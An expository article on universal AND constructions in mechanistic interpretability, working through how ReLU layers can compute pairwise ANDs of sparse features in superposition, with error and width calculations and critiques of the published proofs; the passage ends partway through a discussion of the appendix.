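# Universal AND constructions and the emulation of sparse boolean circuits in superposition

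## The task: computing with more features than neurons

A universal AND construction is a method for setting the weights of one layer of a neural network. Given m true/false properties of an input, it produces a layer whose outputs can be combined in a weighted sum to recover the logical AND of any two properties. The layer has far fewer neurons than there are pairs of properties, and the method works only when few of the properties are true at once.

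This topic belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. This would be much easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable property, but many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving the properties overlapping directions. If that is right, networks presumably also compute with properties stored this way, and the AND of two bits is about the simplest computation for studying how. The theoretical constructions show that suitable weights exist but leave open whether training finds them.

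### Features, directions and interference

The layers here are ReLU layers, which multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, add a list of constants c (the biases), and replace every negative result with zero. The output is ReLU(Wx + c), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is applied to each entry. Each entry of the output is a neuron, and the number of neurons, d, is the layer's width.

A feature is a true/false property of the input, such as "this text is in French", with value 1 or 0. In the simplest arrangement every feature has an input coordinate of its own, and m features then take up m coordinates. Inputs of this sort are basis-aligned. The alternative is to give feature k a direction, its feature vector φₖ, and to add up the vectors of whichever features happen to be true. Writing fₖ(x) for the value of feature k on input x, the activations are

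a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₘ(x)φₘ.

A weighted sum of the activations recovers a feature's value, and the list of weights in that sum is the feature's read-off vector rₖ.

The vectors φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), each representing a feature, have length 1 and dot product 0.6. When only the first feature is true, the activations are (1, 0), and using φ₂ to read off the second feature gives 0.6 instead of 0. This 0.6 is interference, the part of a read-off that comes from other features. When both features are true, the activations are (1.6, 0.8), and each feature reads as 1.6 instead of 1. With only two features, a read-off vector that differs from the feature vector can remove the interference. For the first feature, (1, −0.75) works because its dot product is 1 with φ₁ and 0 with φ₂. If there is a third feature along (0, 1), an exact read-off vector for the first feature must have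 dot product 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0, 1). The only such vector is (1, 0), which again picks up interference of 0.6 from the second feature.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small ReLU networks do this when trained on synthetic data with sparse features. Superposition depends on the feature directions, not on whether a neuron responds to several features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rotation. Turning two perpendicular feature vectors 45 degrees away from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, but the vectors are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere.

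Superposition is workable for two reasons. First, a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues note the known mathematical result that it has room for a number exponential in d if the directions may be slightly off perpendicular. Second, sparsity limits the error from this overlap. Suppose that the feature vectors have length 1, that the dot product of any two is at most μ in size, and that at most s features are true on any one input. Reading off each feature with its own vector then gives an error of at most sμ. If μ = 0.02, the error is at most 0.1 with five features true at once, but it could reach 1, as large as the signal, with fifty.

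### One neuron per pair

The AND of two bits x and y is ReLU(x + y − 1). The sum x + y − 1 is −1 when both bits are 0, 0 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. So a single neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes one AND without error. With m features, giving every pair its own neuron takes m(m−1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for a thousand features.

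Hänni, Mendel and colleagues named the task universal AND, or U-AND, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The input is a list of m bits, and there is one output, bₖ ∧ bₗ, for each unordered pair of distinct positions, where ∧ means AND (and ∨ means OR). Almost all of the 499,500 neurons in the one-per-pair layer are idle at any moment. If five features are true, for example, ten ANDs are true and every other neuron outputs zero. Because so few neurons are active at once, pairs can share them, which greatly reduces the number needed.

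Focusing on AND loses little generality. For bits x and y, AND is the product xy, and every two-input logic gate is a weighted sum of 1, x, y and xy. For example, OR is x + y − xy, and exclusive or is x + y − 2xy. So if weighted sums of a layer's activations can recover x, y and x ∧ y, they can also recover every two-input gate, with an error a few times larger. If each of the three recovered values is within ε of the truth, exclusive or is within 4ε.

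Emulating boolean circuits connects U-AND to larger computations. A layered boolean circuit of width m and depth L passes m bits through L stages. Each stage has m gates working in parallel, each with a fan-in of at most two, meaning it takes at most two bits from the previous stage. A neural network emulates the circuit if weighted sums of its final activations match the circuit's outputs within a stated error. Hänni and colleagues call a circuit s-sparse on an input if at most s bits are true in the input and after every stage. Chains of layers depend on this restriction, which a single stage of NOT gates can violate by turning a few true bits into nearly m.

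### What counts as reading a feature

The usual test in interpretability work is linear separability. A feature is linearly separable in the activations if some weighted sum comes out higher on every input where the feature is true than on any input where it is false. The gap between the two groups may be as small as one likes, and for that reason Hänni and colleagues call this a weak linear representation. They build their theory on a stricter condition. Features are ε-linearly represented if each has a read-off vector, with a constant term allowed, such that

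|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

on every permitted input x. For ε below 1/2 the condition implies separability, with a gap of more than 1 − 2ε.

Two bits, x and y, are enough to show the difference. The sum x + y separates their AND without a ReLU, because it is 2 when the AND is true and at most 1 otherwise. But a weighted sum plus a constant is a poor estimate of the AND's value. The best such estimate is (x + y)/2 − 1/4, which is off by exactly 1/4 in all four cases. No other choice of weights and constant can do better, because the estimates at (0,0) and (1,1) always have the same total as those at (0,1) and (1,0), whereas the true AND values total 1 and 0. The four errors together must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

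An error of 1/4 is too large for any further computation. Suppose a later layer needs the total of x₁ ∧ x₂ and x₃ ∧ x₄. Adding the two linear estimates gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which doesn't depend on how the bits are paired. The result is 1/2 both when only x₁ and x₂ are true, where the right answer is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are true, where the right answer is 0. The ReLU brings the error below what linear sums can reach.

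Hänni and colleagues support their stricter definition with two theorems. The first, Theorem 9, shows that two features can be linearly separable even though no further ReLU layer makes either their AND or their OR linearly separable. The proof sketch uses all points (x₁, x₂) of a square with coordinates between −1 and 1, and the features "x₁ > 0" and "x₂ > 0". Points on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and a ReLU layer has bounded slope, so no read-off can jump from false to true between them.

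As it stands, this argument excludes only a read-off with error below 1/2, not separability. The smaller of x₁ and x₂ is positive exactly when both are, and a ReLU layer can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ itself written as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). Changing one symbol fixes the proof. Let the second feature be "x₂ ≥ 0", suppose that some continuous read-off separates the AND, and let c be the supremum of its values on false points. Points with x₁ > 0 and x₂ = 0 are true but have false points arbitrarily near, so by continuity their value is c. Points with x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 are false but have true points arbitrarily near, so their value is also c. A true point and a false point then share a value, which contradicts separability. The same reasoning applies to OR, and to any number of further layers, since whatever ReLU layers compute is continuous.

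The repaired example still needs infinitely many inputs and no gap between true and false. A list of m bits has only finitely many values, so the smaller-of-two device always separates the AND of two separable features. But the new gap may be as small as the smaller of the two old ones, and widening a gap of size δ to size 1 takes weights of order 1/δ, which magnify any noise by the same factor. This loss of accuracy is a better reason than Theorem 9 to require a bound on the error.

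Theorem 10 is the positive counterpart. If two features are ε-linearly represented, then a layer of two neurons makes their AND and their OR ε′-linearly represented, for some ε′. The proof feeds the read-offs r₁·a and r₂·a into one neuron each and combines the results. The printed formulas add the first neuron to itself, evidently by mistake. Averaging the two neurons and subtracting 1/4 gives the AND within 1/4 + ε, and adding 1/4 instead gives the OR with the same error bound. This is the same as the linear estimate, whose error is too large to be useful. The one-neuron AND, ReLU(r₁·a + r₂·a − 1), is much more accurate. The ReLU's input is within 2ε of x + y − 1, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its output is within 2ε of the AND.

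A deep network would still fail if the error doubled at each step, since an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six steps. Hänni and colleagues remark that a wider layer can hold the error at ε, but leave the construction to the reader. One solution sets u = r₁·a + r₂·a and takes 3·ReLU(u − 4/3) − 3·ReLU(u − 5/3). This is exactly 0 for u up to 4/3 and exactly 1 from 5/3 upwards. Since x + y is 0, 1 or 2 and u is within 2ε of it, the output has no error for any ε up to 1/6. The construction relies on a known gap between the values for true and false, which ε-linear representation guarantees but separability alone does not.

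### The criterion in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues judged their networks differently, by how accurately they reconstructed the features. Their main model compresses a list of feature values x, here numbers between 0 and 1, into a shorter vector Wx and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance and summed over the data. Hänni and colleagues adapt this standard to true/false features and call the result a ReLU-linear representation. It requires the error of a ReLU read-off, measured as a distance over all m features together, to be below ε on average over inputs.

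Both changes, the ReLU and the average, make a large difference, as an example with two features in one dimension shows. Shi and colleagues give the features opposite directions, +1 and −1, so the single activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The table includes their ReLU decoder and adds a linear read-off of the first feature.

| Features true | h | Correct f₁ | ReLU(h) | h/2 + 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
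| first only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| second only | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the two features are never true together, the last row drops out. The first feature is then linearly separable and the ReLU recovers it exactly, but no linear decoder (a weighted sum plus a constant) gets its worst-case error below 1/4. If the features can both be true, "both" and "neither" produce the same activation, so no decoder can tell them apart. The ReLU decoder's average error is still small if the features are rare. When each feature is true independently with probability p, it fails on only a fraction p² of inputs, and Shi and colleagues calculate that it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are.

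An average-error standard suits a network whose last step is reconstruction, but it has two drawbacks for computation. First, reading off features with ReLUs takes one neuron per feature, which superposition was meant to avoid. Second, a neuron in the next layer takes its weighted sum before any ReLU acts, so negative interference that the decoder would have removed stays in the sum and can cancel a true signal. Hänni and colleagues still treat their own definition as provisional, and allow that later evidence about real networks might call for another.

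### The state of the subject before 2024

The 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In their experiments, a network with dense features kept only as many as it had dimensions, choosing the most important ones and ignoring the rest. As the features became sparser, it packed in more, first as pairs in opposite directions and later in other shapes, such as five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane. The paper also included one computation, the absolute value, but its inputs were not in superposition. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later wrote that the toy model shows how to compress sparse variables into a small vector and read them out again, but leaves open how to compute on them while they are compressed.

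Scherlis and colleagues came closer to computing AND in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). They studied neurons that square their input, which can be combined to compute products because xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. According to Hänni and colleagues, the model uses a small number of these neurons to approximate polynomials of degree two, but does part of the computation outside superposition. They add that none of the earlier toy models computed on inputs already in superposition, as a layer must do when its input is the previous layer's compressed output. One part of the paper by Elhage and colleagues stores up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, so Hänni and colleagues go too far when they also say that all these models require features of declining importance.

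The results from 2024 onwards mostly describe how the necessary width grows as m becomes large, and they use two pieces of shorthand. Õ(g) means "at most g, up to a constant factor and some power of log m". The omitted factors can be huge at realistic sizes (the fourth power of the natural logarithm of a million is about 36,000), so such a bound does not give a usable neuron count. A statement holds "outside negligible probability" if its chance of failing shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. This probability is over the random choice of weights, not over inputs. For a fixed s, at most mˢ inputs have exactly s true features, so the sum of their chances of failure tends to zero as m grows. For large enough m, at least one choice of weights must therefore work on every such input.

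## The first construction: neurons that watch random subsets

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) published the first solution to the universal AND task in a January forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. Mendel and Hänni had posed the problem, and Vaintrob found the construction. Hänni and colleagues, joined by Lawrence Chan, published it as Theorem 1 of a paper that August.

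Each neuron in the new construction has many randomly chosen inputs, rather than the two it has in the one-per-pair layer. A bias keeps the neuron at zero unless at least two of its inputs are true. You can't tell from a single neuron's output which two features activated it. But any given pair of features feeds into a number of the same neurons, whose other inputs vary. Averaging over those neurons keeps the signal from the pair and dilutes everything else.

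### The weights and the read-off

The inputs are basis-aligned. Each input weight is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every bias is −1. A neuron outputs max(0, t − 1) when t of the features it connects to are true. For example, a neuron that connects to features 2, 5 and 9 outputs 1 when exactly two of them are true, 2 when all three are, and 0 otherwise.

The read-off for the AND of features k and l averages the outputs of the neurons that connect to both. If there are n such neurons, the read-off vector has the entry 1/n for each of them and 0 everywhere else. A neuron connects to both features with probability p², so n is dp² on average.

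This read-off is never too low. If both features are true, each of the n neurons outputs at least 1, and if the AND is false, the average is at least 0 because ReLU outputs are never negative. The read-off can be too high, but only because of other true features that connect to the same neurons.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni point out that the layer also represents the ANDs in a second sense. Each pair has a vector with a 1 for every neuron in the pair's set and a 0 for every other neuron. The layer's activations are roughly the sum of these vectors over the pairs whose AND is true, and the vectors are nearly perpendicular because two pairs share few neurons. The ANDs therefore have feature vectors as well as read-off vectors, and a later layer would receive them as feature vectors.

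### The error in each case

How much the other features add depends on how many of the pair's own features are true. Suppose s features are true in total.

If both k and l are true, s − 2 other features are true. Each neuron in the pair's set starts at 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and gains 1 for every other true feature that connects to it. Each of these s − 2 features connects to a given neuron with probability p, so the mean read-off is 1 + (s − 2)p.

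If only one of k and l is true, that feature cancels the bias, and the neuron outputs the number of other true features connected to it. There are s − 1 other true features, each connected with probability p, so the mean read-off is (s − 1)p, when it should be 0.

If neither is true, a neuron outputs a nonzero value only when it is connected to at least two of the s other features. Let X be the number connected to it. Then max(0, X − 1) equals X − 1, plus 1 when X = 0, so its mean is sp − 1 + (1 − p)ˢ. For small p this is about s(s − 1)p²/2, much smaller than the error with one feature true.

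The mean error from interference is proportional to p, which favours sparse connections, but the mean number of neurons per pair is proportional to p². Halving p therefore halves the mean error, but keeping the same number of neurons per pair takes four times as many neurons in total.

### A thousand features

If there are m = 1,000 features, at most s = 3 of them true at once, with d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, each neuron connects to about 50 features, which form more than 1,200 pairs. About 25 neurons connect to both features in any given pair, and the layer has about one neuron for every 50 of the 499,500 pairs.

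The table gives the mean read-offs when exactly three features are true. The standard deviations are for a pair with exactly 25 neurons and reflect the random choice of connections.

| The pair's own features | Pairs in this position | Correct AND | Mean read-off | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 3 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| one true | 2,991 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| neither true | 496,506 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

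On these figures the layer works well. True ANDs read slightly above 1, and false ones read far below that. About five in six of the "neither" pairs read exactly 0, because none of their 25 neurons connects to two of the three true features. For a random choice of three true features, the chance that at least one of the 499,497 false ANDs reads 1/2 or more is at most about one in twenty.

But ε-linear representation has to hold on every permitted input, and there are 166 million ways to choose three true features out of a thousand. The number of neurons per pair has a standard deviation of 5, and across half a million pairs the smallest set has only five or six neurons. For a pair with such a small set, some of the 998 other features will connect to far more of its neurons than the expected one in twenty.

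For a pair with six neurons, on average about two of the other 998 features connect to three or more of the six. If two such features are true and only one member of the pair is true, each neuron outputs the number of these two features connected to it. The six outputs add up to at least 3 + 3 = 6, so their average is at least 1 and the AND reads as true although it is false. A true AND reads exactly 1 when no third feature is present, so no threshold on this read-off can separate the two cases.

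Larger sets can fail in the same way, though less often. Summing the binomial probabilities over all set sizes shows that a random layer has, on average, about eight pairs for which some input makes a false AND read 1 or more. These are a tiny fraction of the pairs, but they raise the worst-case error to 1, ten times the mean error with one feature true. Drawing the weights again won't help much, since nearly every draw has some pairs like this. At this size the construction works well on average but doesn't meet the criterion used in the theory behind it.

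### One layer, two descriptions

One could object that such a layer doesn't compute in superposition, because each neuron computes, without error, how far the number of true features in its subset exceeds one. A list of the 10,000 subsets would then fully explain the layer. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni raise this objection themselves and concede that it has some force. Describing the layer by its neurons takes about m√d connections, up to logarithms, while describing it by its ANDs requires a set of neurons for each of about m²/2 pairs. In the example above, the first description lists 500,000 connections and the second lists 12.5 million entries across the pairs' sets.

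They answer that the better description depends on what the subsets are and how later layers use the neuron's output. If the features connected to a neuron form a natural family (signs that a picture shows a dog, say) and later layers use the neuron's output as it is, then the neuron is the sensible unit. If the subsets are arbitrary and later layers read particular ANDs, a list of neurons would explain very little. They think the second situation is more likely if superposition is common in real networks, but the construction does not establish whether it is common.

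### How dense the connections should be

The general result needs a rule for choosing p and d as m grows. At a minimum, every pair must have a neuron. An anonymous, undated set of notes on the forum post, *Computation in Superposition*, derives the condition for this. A pair has no neuron with probability about exp(−dp²), and there are about m²/2 pairs, so p must exceed √(2 log m / d). In the example this minimum is 0.037, a little below the 0.05 used. But one neuron per pair isn't enough for a small worst-case error, as the pairs with six neurons show.

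Hänni and colleagues therefore choose a larger value, p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair log⁴m neurons on average. The fourth power makes the proof simple. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that a sum of independent random choices strays far from its mean. Here it shows that the number of neurons for a given pair falls outside the range log⁴m ± log³m with probability at most 2·exp(−(log m)²/3). There are fewer than m² pairs, so every pair has close to log⁴m neurons, except with negligible probability.

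The proof then bounds the error by a term of order s³log⁴m/d when neither feature is true, and of order s²log²m/√d when at least one is. Both bounds are a factor of s larger than the means derived above, because the proof assumes that every affected neuron receives the greatest possible interference instead of adding up the actual connections. Since s is fixed in Theorem 1, this extra factor doesn't change how the width grows with m.

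The last step of the proof makes the width larger than necessary. For fixed s, the larger of the two error bounds is log²m/√d, and setting it equal to ε gives a width of log⁴m/ε². The printed proof instead concludes that the error is O(log⁴m/√d), which gives a width of log⁸m/ε². This conclusion seems to combine the numerator from one case with the denominator from the other. It is still a valid upper bound, but the case analysis doesn't require the eighth power. At a width of log⁸m/ε², the bounds from the two cases give an error of order ε/log²m, far below the ε that the theorem requires.

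Both widths are Õ(1/ε²), which is all that Theorem 1 states, but they give very different neuron counts. Suppose that ε = 0.1, logarithms are natural, and every hidden constant is 1. For m = 100,000 features, the eighth-power formula then gives 31 billion neurons, about six times as many as one neuron per pair would take. For a million features, it gives 133 billion, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair. The two counts are equal at a little below 400,000 features. The formula gives fewer neurons than features only when there are more than 100 trillion features.

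Most of this cost comes from the bound and not from the construction. A more careful choice of p gives a guarantee with every constant included. Let p = ε/(2s), and call a third feature bad for a pair if it connects to at least a fraction 2p of the pair's neurons, which is twice the expected share. If no pair has a bad third feature, then up to s other true features raise a read-off by less than s × 2p = ε in total. By the Chernoff bound, a given feature is bad for a pair with n neurons with probability at most exp(−pn/3). There are fewer than m³/2 combinations of a pair and a third feature, so it is enough for pn to be at least 9 log m for every pair. A width of

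d = 144·s³·log m/ε³

makes the average value of pn twice as large as that, which leaves ample room for pairs with fewer neurons than average. The expected number of bad combinations is then below about one half, so some choice of the random weights has none.

The table compares the four widths for ε = 0.1. The last column is for s = 3, and its formula is the only one of the three with actual constants.

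| m | One neuron per pair | log⁸m/ε² | log⁴m/ε² | 144·s³·log m/ε³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 518 million | 228,000 | 27 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 5.2 billion | 720,000 | 36 million |
| 100,000 | 5.0 billion | 31 billion | 1.8 million | 45 million |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 133 billion | 3.6 million | 54 million |

The fourth-power column looks best, but it doesn't account for sparsity. With three features true, the mean error when one member of the pair is true is 2p. Keeping that error at 0.1 requires halving p, which quadruples the width. At a thousand features, the width then already exceeds one neuron per pair. The guaranteed width starts out much too large but hardly grows, because it depends on log m rather than on a high power of it. It becomes smaller than the one-per-pair layer before m reaches 10,000 and is over a hundred times smaller at 100,000.

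Allowing larger errors also reduces the number of neurons needed considerably. For errors below 1/2, which is enough to tell true from false, the same formula gives about 215,000 neurons at m = 1,000 and s = 3, less than half the one-per-pair count. So the construction saves neurons in the worst case at moderate sizes, but far less than the fifty-fold saving suggested by the averages in the thousand-feature example.

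### When the width grows as a power of m

Widening the layer reduces the average error in line with the formula log²m/√d. If d grew in proportion to m, for example, the average error would fall roughly as 1/√m. The worst-case error does not fall this way, because the choice p = log²m/√d makes the connections sparser as the layer widens, leaving each pair with about log⁴m neurons however large d is.

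Three features share dp³ = log⁶m/√d neurons on average, which drops below one once d exceeds log¹²m. Most triples then share no neurons and cause no error, but a few still share one. If a neuron connects to features j, k and l, and only j and k are true, it outputs 1. The readout for the AND of k and l, which is false, is then at least 1 divided by the number of neurons in its set, or about 1/log⁴m. Widening the layer makes such triples rarer but doesn't reduce the error on them. They disappear only when d approaches m⁶, far more than the roughly m²/2 neurons needed to give each pair its own.

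Denser connections solve part of the problem. The worst-case error of the averaging read-off is at least about p, the mean error from a single interfering feature, and at least about 1/(dp²), the effect of one shared neuron. The first bound rises with p and the second falls, and both equal d^(−1/3) at p = d^(−1/3). With random connections and this read-off, the worst-case error therefore can't fall faster than about d^(−1/3), and an error ε that shrinks as a power of m requires a width of at least about 1/ε³. The exponent of 2 in Theorem 1 holds only because the theorem fixes ε first and then lets m grow. This distinction matters little at realistic sizes, because with d = m, three features share less than one neuron on average only beyond about 10²⁰ features.

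In the appendix, Hänni and colleagues derive Theorem 1 a second time, as Corollary 12, from a more general result on layers that compute a chosen list of ANDs. The appendix assumes throughout that d grows at least as fast as some positive power of m. But the width in Corollary 12 grows only as a power of log m, which is slower than any positive power of m, so the corollary falls outside the assumptions used to prove the general result. The case-by-case argument in the main text has no such restriction, so it supports Theorem 1 better, and setting p = ε/(2s) makes it fully explicit, as above.

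### What the first authors claimed about finite sizes

A reader of the forum post noticed that the formula for p, log²m/√d, fails at small sizes. The authors had mentioned in the comments an experiment with 100 features and 100 neurons, and the reader asked what p had been, because the formula gives about 2.12 at that size and a probability can't exceed 1. The reader guessed that the width would have to rise to about 2,000 to give a reasonable value. With 100 features and 2,000 neurons, the formula gives a valid probability of 0.47, but each neuron would connect to nearly half of the features. If the layer has as many neurons as features, the formula stays above 1 until there are about 5,500 of each.

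The experiment had used a different layer, with dense random weights and a learned read-off. In a reply in the comments to the forum post, the authors said they had built all the post's algorithms by hand with asymptotic efficiency in mind, "without any guarantees that they will perform well at finite d". They hadn't tried hard to optimise even the asymptotic behaviour, and had tracked every quantity only up to constant factors, which would matter at any particular size. They thought the important point was that algorithms of this kind exist at all for large d. They didn't expect real networks to have weights of exactly 0 and 1, and thought networks probably do something messier and potentially much more efficient. In the post itself, they report that rough calculations and experiments gave high interference at widths of a few hundred neurons.

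The anonymous notes reach a similar conclusion using numbers based on a real language model. They assume roughly 4,000 features, 10 to 20 of them true at once, and a layer of about 500 neurons, from a 2023 study in which the AI company Anthropic extracted features from a small model. (Those features describe the neurons' outputs, not their inputs, so the match with the construction is loose.) To keep interference low, p must be well below 1 divided by the number of true features, or 0.05 to 0.1. To give every pair a neuron, p must be above 0.18, so no value satisfies both conditions. By the notes' calculation, with p = 0.03 only 36 per cent of the pairs would have even one neuron from which to read their AND. Meeting the notes' condition for covering every pair at that value of p would take about 18,000 neurons, some 37 times the actual width.

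## When the inputs are already in superposition

The random-subset layer takes inputs in which every feature has its own coordinate, but its outputs represent the ANDs along overlapping directions. A second layer would therefore receive a vector of d numbers that represents more than d features. Theorem 2 of Hänni and colleagues extends the construction to such inputs.

Suppose that the m feature vectors are random directions of length 1 in d dimensions. The dot product of the activations with φₖ then gives a noisy estimate of feature k. Each neuron adds up the estimates for the features in its random subset, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, just as it did with exact values. Estimating and adding are both weighted sums, so one set of weights can do both. A neuron connected to features 2, 5 and 9 has the weight vector φ₂ + φ₅ + φ₉ and outputs

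ReLU((φ₂ + φ₅ + φ₉)·a − 1).

If the estimates were exact, the layer would produce the same outputs as before, and averaging over the neurons shared by two features would again recover their AND. According to the proof sketch for Theorem 2, the two layers are approximately equal and tracking the errors gives the required width, but the sketch omits this calculation. The errors are the difficulty because each neuron sums one error for every feature in its subset.

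### How the noise adds up

A neuron connects to each of the m features with probability p, so its subset has about pm members. Suppose first that a single feature outside the subset is true. Every estimate in the neuron's sum should then be 0, but each equals the dot product of two random directions, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Independent errors partly cancel, and a sum of pm of them has a standard deviation of √(pm) times that of one. The noise in the neuron's input is therefore about

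√(pm) × 1/√d = √(pm/d).

With s features true, there are s times as many error terms, and the noise grows to √(spm/d). The neuron has to distinguish a total of 1 from a total of 2, so the noise must stay well below 1. For a fixed s, this limits each neuron to fewer than about d features. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* also found, in January 2024, that neurons start to misfire once each connects to about d features.

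The number of features per neuron depends on p, which can't go much below 1/√d, because two features share only dp² neurons on average and most pairs would then have none. Setting p = 1/√d, and ignoring logarithms, gives each neuron m/√d features and a noise of

√(s·m/d^1.5).

For a fixed s, the layer therefore works only while m is below about d^1.5, or equivalently while the width d is at least about m^(2/3). At this limit, the layer still computes about d³/2 ANDs with d neurons.

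Width affects this result through both the dimension of the input vector, which determines how noisy each estimate is, and the number of neurons, which determines how sparse the connections can be. For an input with d₀ dimensions and a layer with d neurons, the January post gives the limit on m as d₀√d. Doubling the input dimension therefore doubles the number of features the layer can handle, while doubling the number of neurons raises it by only about 40 per cent.

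The limit also prevents one universal AND layer from directly feeding another. A first layer with d basis-aligned features produces about d²/2 ANDs, which is more than d^1.5 for any sizeable d, so a second layer of the same width could not take them all as inputs.

### What the calculation assumes

Superposition is possible here only because the errors cancel. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to pm/√d, which equals m/d at the smallest workable p. Keeping that sum below 1 would require fewer features than dimensions. The errors can be assumed to cancel in Theorem 2 because the designer chooses the feature vectors at random. In a deeper network, however, earlier layers set the directions, and the errors may be correlated.

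The square-root rule describes typical noise, but an ε-linear representation has to hold on every permitted input. Once the weights are fixed, each true feature contributes a fixed amount of noise to each neuron. There are only dm such amounts, and the largest is about √(2 log(dm)) times the typical one. With s features true, a neuron's noise is at most s times this largest amount. For a fixed s, covering the worst case therefore adds only a polylogarithmic factor and leaves the exponent unchanged.

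Noise also biases a neuron's output when its input is at the ReLU's threshold. When exactly one feature in the neuron's subset is true, the input should be 0, but the ReLU passes positive noise and blocks negative noise. The output therefore averages about 0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and averaging over more neurons doesn't reduce this. Keeping the resulting error below ε requires a width proportional to m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

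The two-neuron device used earlier to stop errors from growing, 3·ReLU(u − 4/3) − 3·ReLU(u − 5/3), also works here if u is the sum of estimates that the neuron computes before subtracting 1. Noise below 1/3 then has no effect on the output. Using the device doubles the number of neurons the layer needs, but ε no longer affects the m^(2/3) term.

### Ten thousand neurons

If d = 10,000, the smallest workable p is 0.01, ignoring logarithms, and each estimate has noise of 0.01. The table shows what happens as the number of features grows.

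| Features | Features per neuron | Noise from one true feature | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 50 million |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 500 billion |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 quadrillion |

At a million features (d^1.5), the noise from a single true feature is as large as the signal. The last row has d² features, the number that a width of √m would have to support, and the noise there is ten times the signal.

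Restoring the logarithms makes the noise much worse. With 100,000 features, giving every pair a neuron requires p to be about 0.048, not 0.01. Each neuron then connects to about 4,800 features, and the typical noise rises from 0.32 to 0.69. Even 10,000 features, which would fit into 10,000 dimensions with no overlap, are too many for error-free operation. They require p to be about 0.043, which gives a typical noise of 0.21. Among the 100 million combinations of a neuron and a true feature, several dozen have noise above 1, which is enough to activate a neuron that should be inactive.

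### Two published widths

Hänni and colleagues give two different widths. In the abstract and the caption of their first figure, they say that Õ(m^(2/3)) neurons suffice even when the inputs are in superposition, but Theorem 2 gives a width of Õ(√m/ε²). For a million features, ignoring logarithms and treating ε as a constant, the first width is 10,000 neurons and the second is 1,000.

Theorem 6 extends the construction to circuits of several stages, computed in a single layer using ANDs of more than two features. It gives a width of Õ(√m) and an error of Õ(m^(−1/3)), but these belong to different settings. Elsewhere in the paper, read-off errors for layers of this kind are about 1/√d, which equals m^(−1/3) when d is m^(2/3) but the larger m^(−1/4) when d is √m. The pairing doesn't follow from Theorem 2 either, because that theorem's formula gives a width of m^(7/6) at that error, which is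 more neurons than features.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a paper on the geometry of overlapping feature vectors, describes the 2024 result as emulating circuits of width Õ(d^(3/2)). Up to logarithmic factors, d then scales as the two-thirds power of the width, as in Theorem 2, but for deep circuits instead of a single layer.

A footnote in the January post may explain where the square root came from, although neither the post nor the paper makes the connection. The post derives the limit of d^1.5 by requiring every neuron to fire correctly. The footnote suggests that some misfiring might be acceptable if the signal still exceeds the noise when averaged over all the neurons a pair shares. With r neurons per pair, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √r, so each neuron could connect to about rd features. Giving each pair r neurons requires p = √(r/d), and dividing rd by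 this p gives m = √r·d^1.5. If r could be as large as d, the layer would handle d² features, and the required width would be √m. In an appendix to the later paper, Hänni and colleagues likewise expect that networks can store and compute with about d² features.

The footnote presents this only as a possibility, and it leaves out what heavy noise does to a ReLU. Let x and y be the two features of a pair. When the noise σ is much larger than 1, the average output of a shared neuron is approximately

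0.4σ + u/2 + 0.2u²/σ, where u = x + y − 1.

The first two terms are just a linear function of x and y, and no linear function can estimate the AND with an error below 1/4. The AND enters only through the last term, because u² = 1 − x − y + 2xy. Its coefficient there is 0.4/σ, so the read-off has to multiply the average by about 2.5σ to bring the AND up to size 1. Doing so also multiplies the remaining noise in the average, which is about 0.6σ/√r. The result is an error of about 1.5σ²/√r. Substituting σ² = spm/d and √r = p√d gives

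1.5·s·m/d^1.5.

The connection probability p cancels out because denser connections give each pair more neurons to average over, but also add an offsetting amount of noise that flattens the response to the AND. This rough calculation suggests that tolerating misfires doesn't move the limit beyond d^1.5 as long as the read-off averages over the neurons that a pair shares.

### The proof in the appendix

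The appendix restates Theorem 2 as Corollary 13 and derives it in one sentence from Theorem 11, which concerns targeted AND layers. These layers compute only a chosen list of ANDs. The corollary applies Theorem 11 to the list of all pairs, which is a problem because that list is very long.

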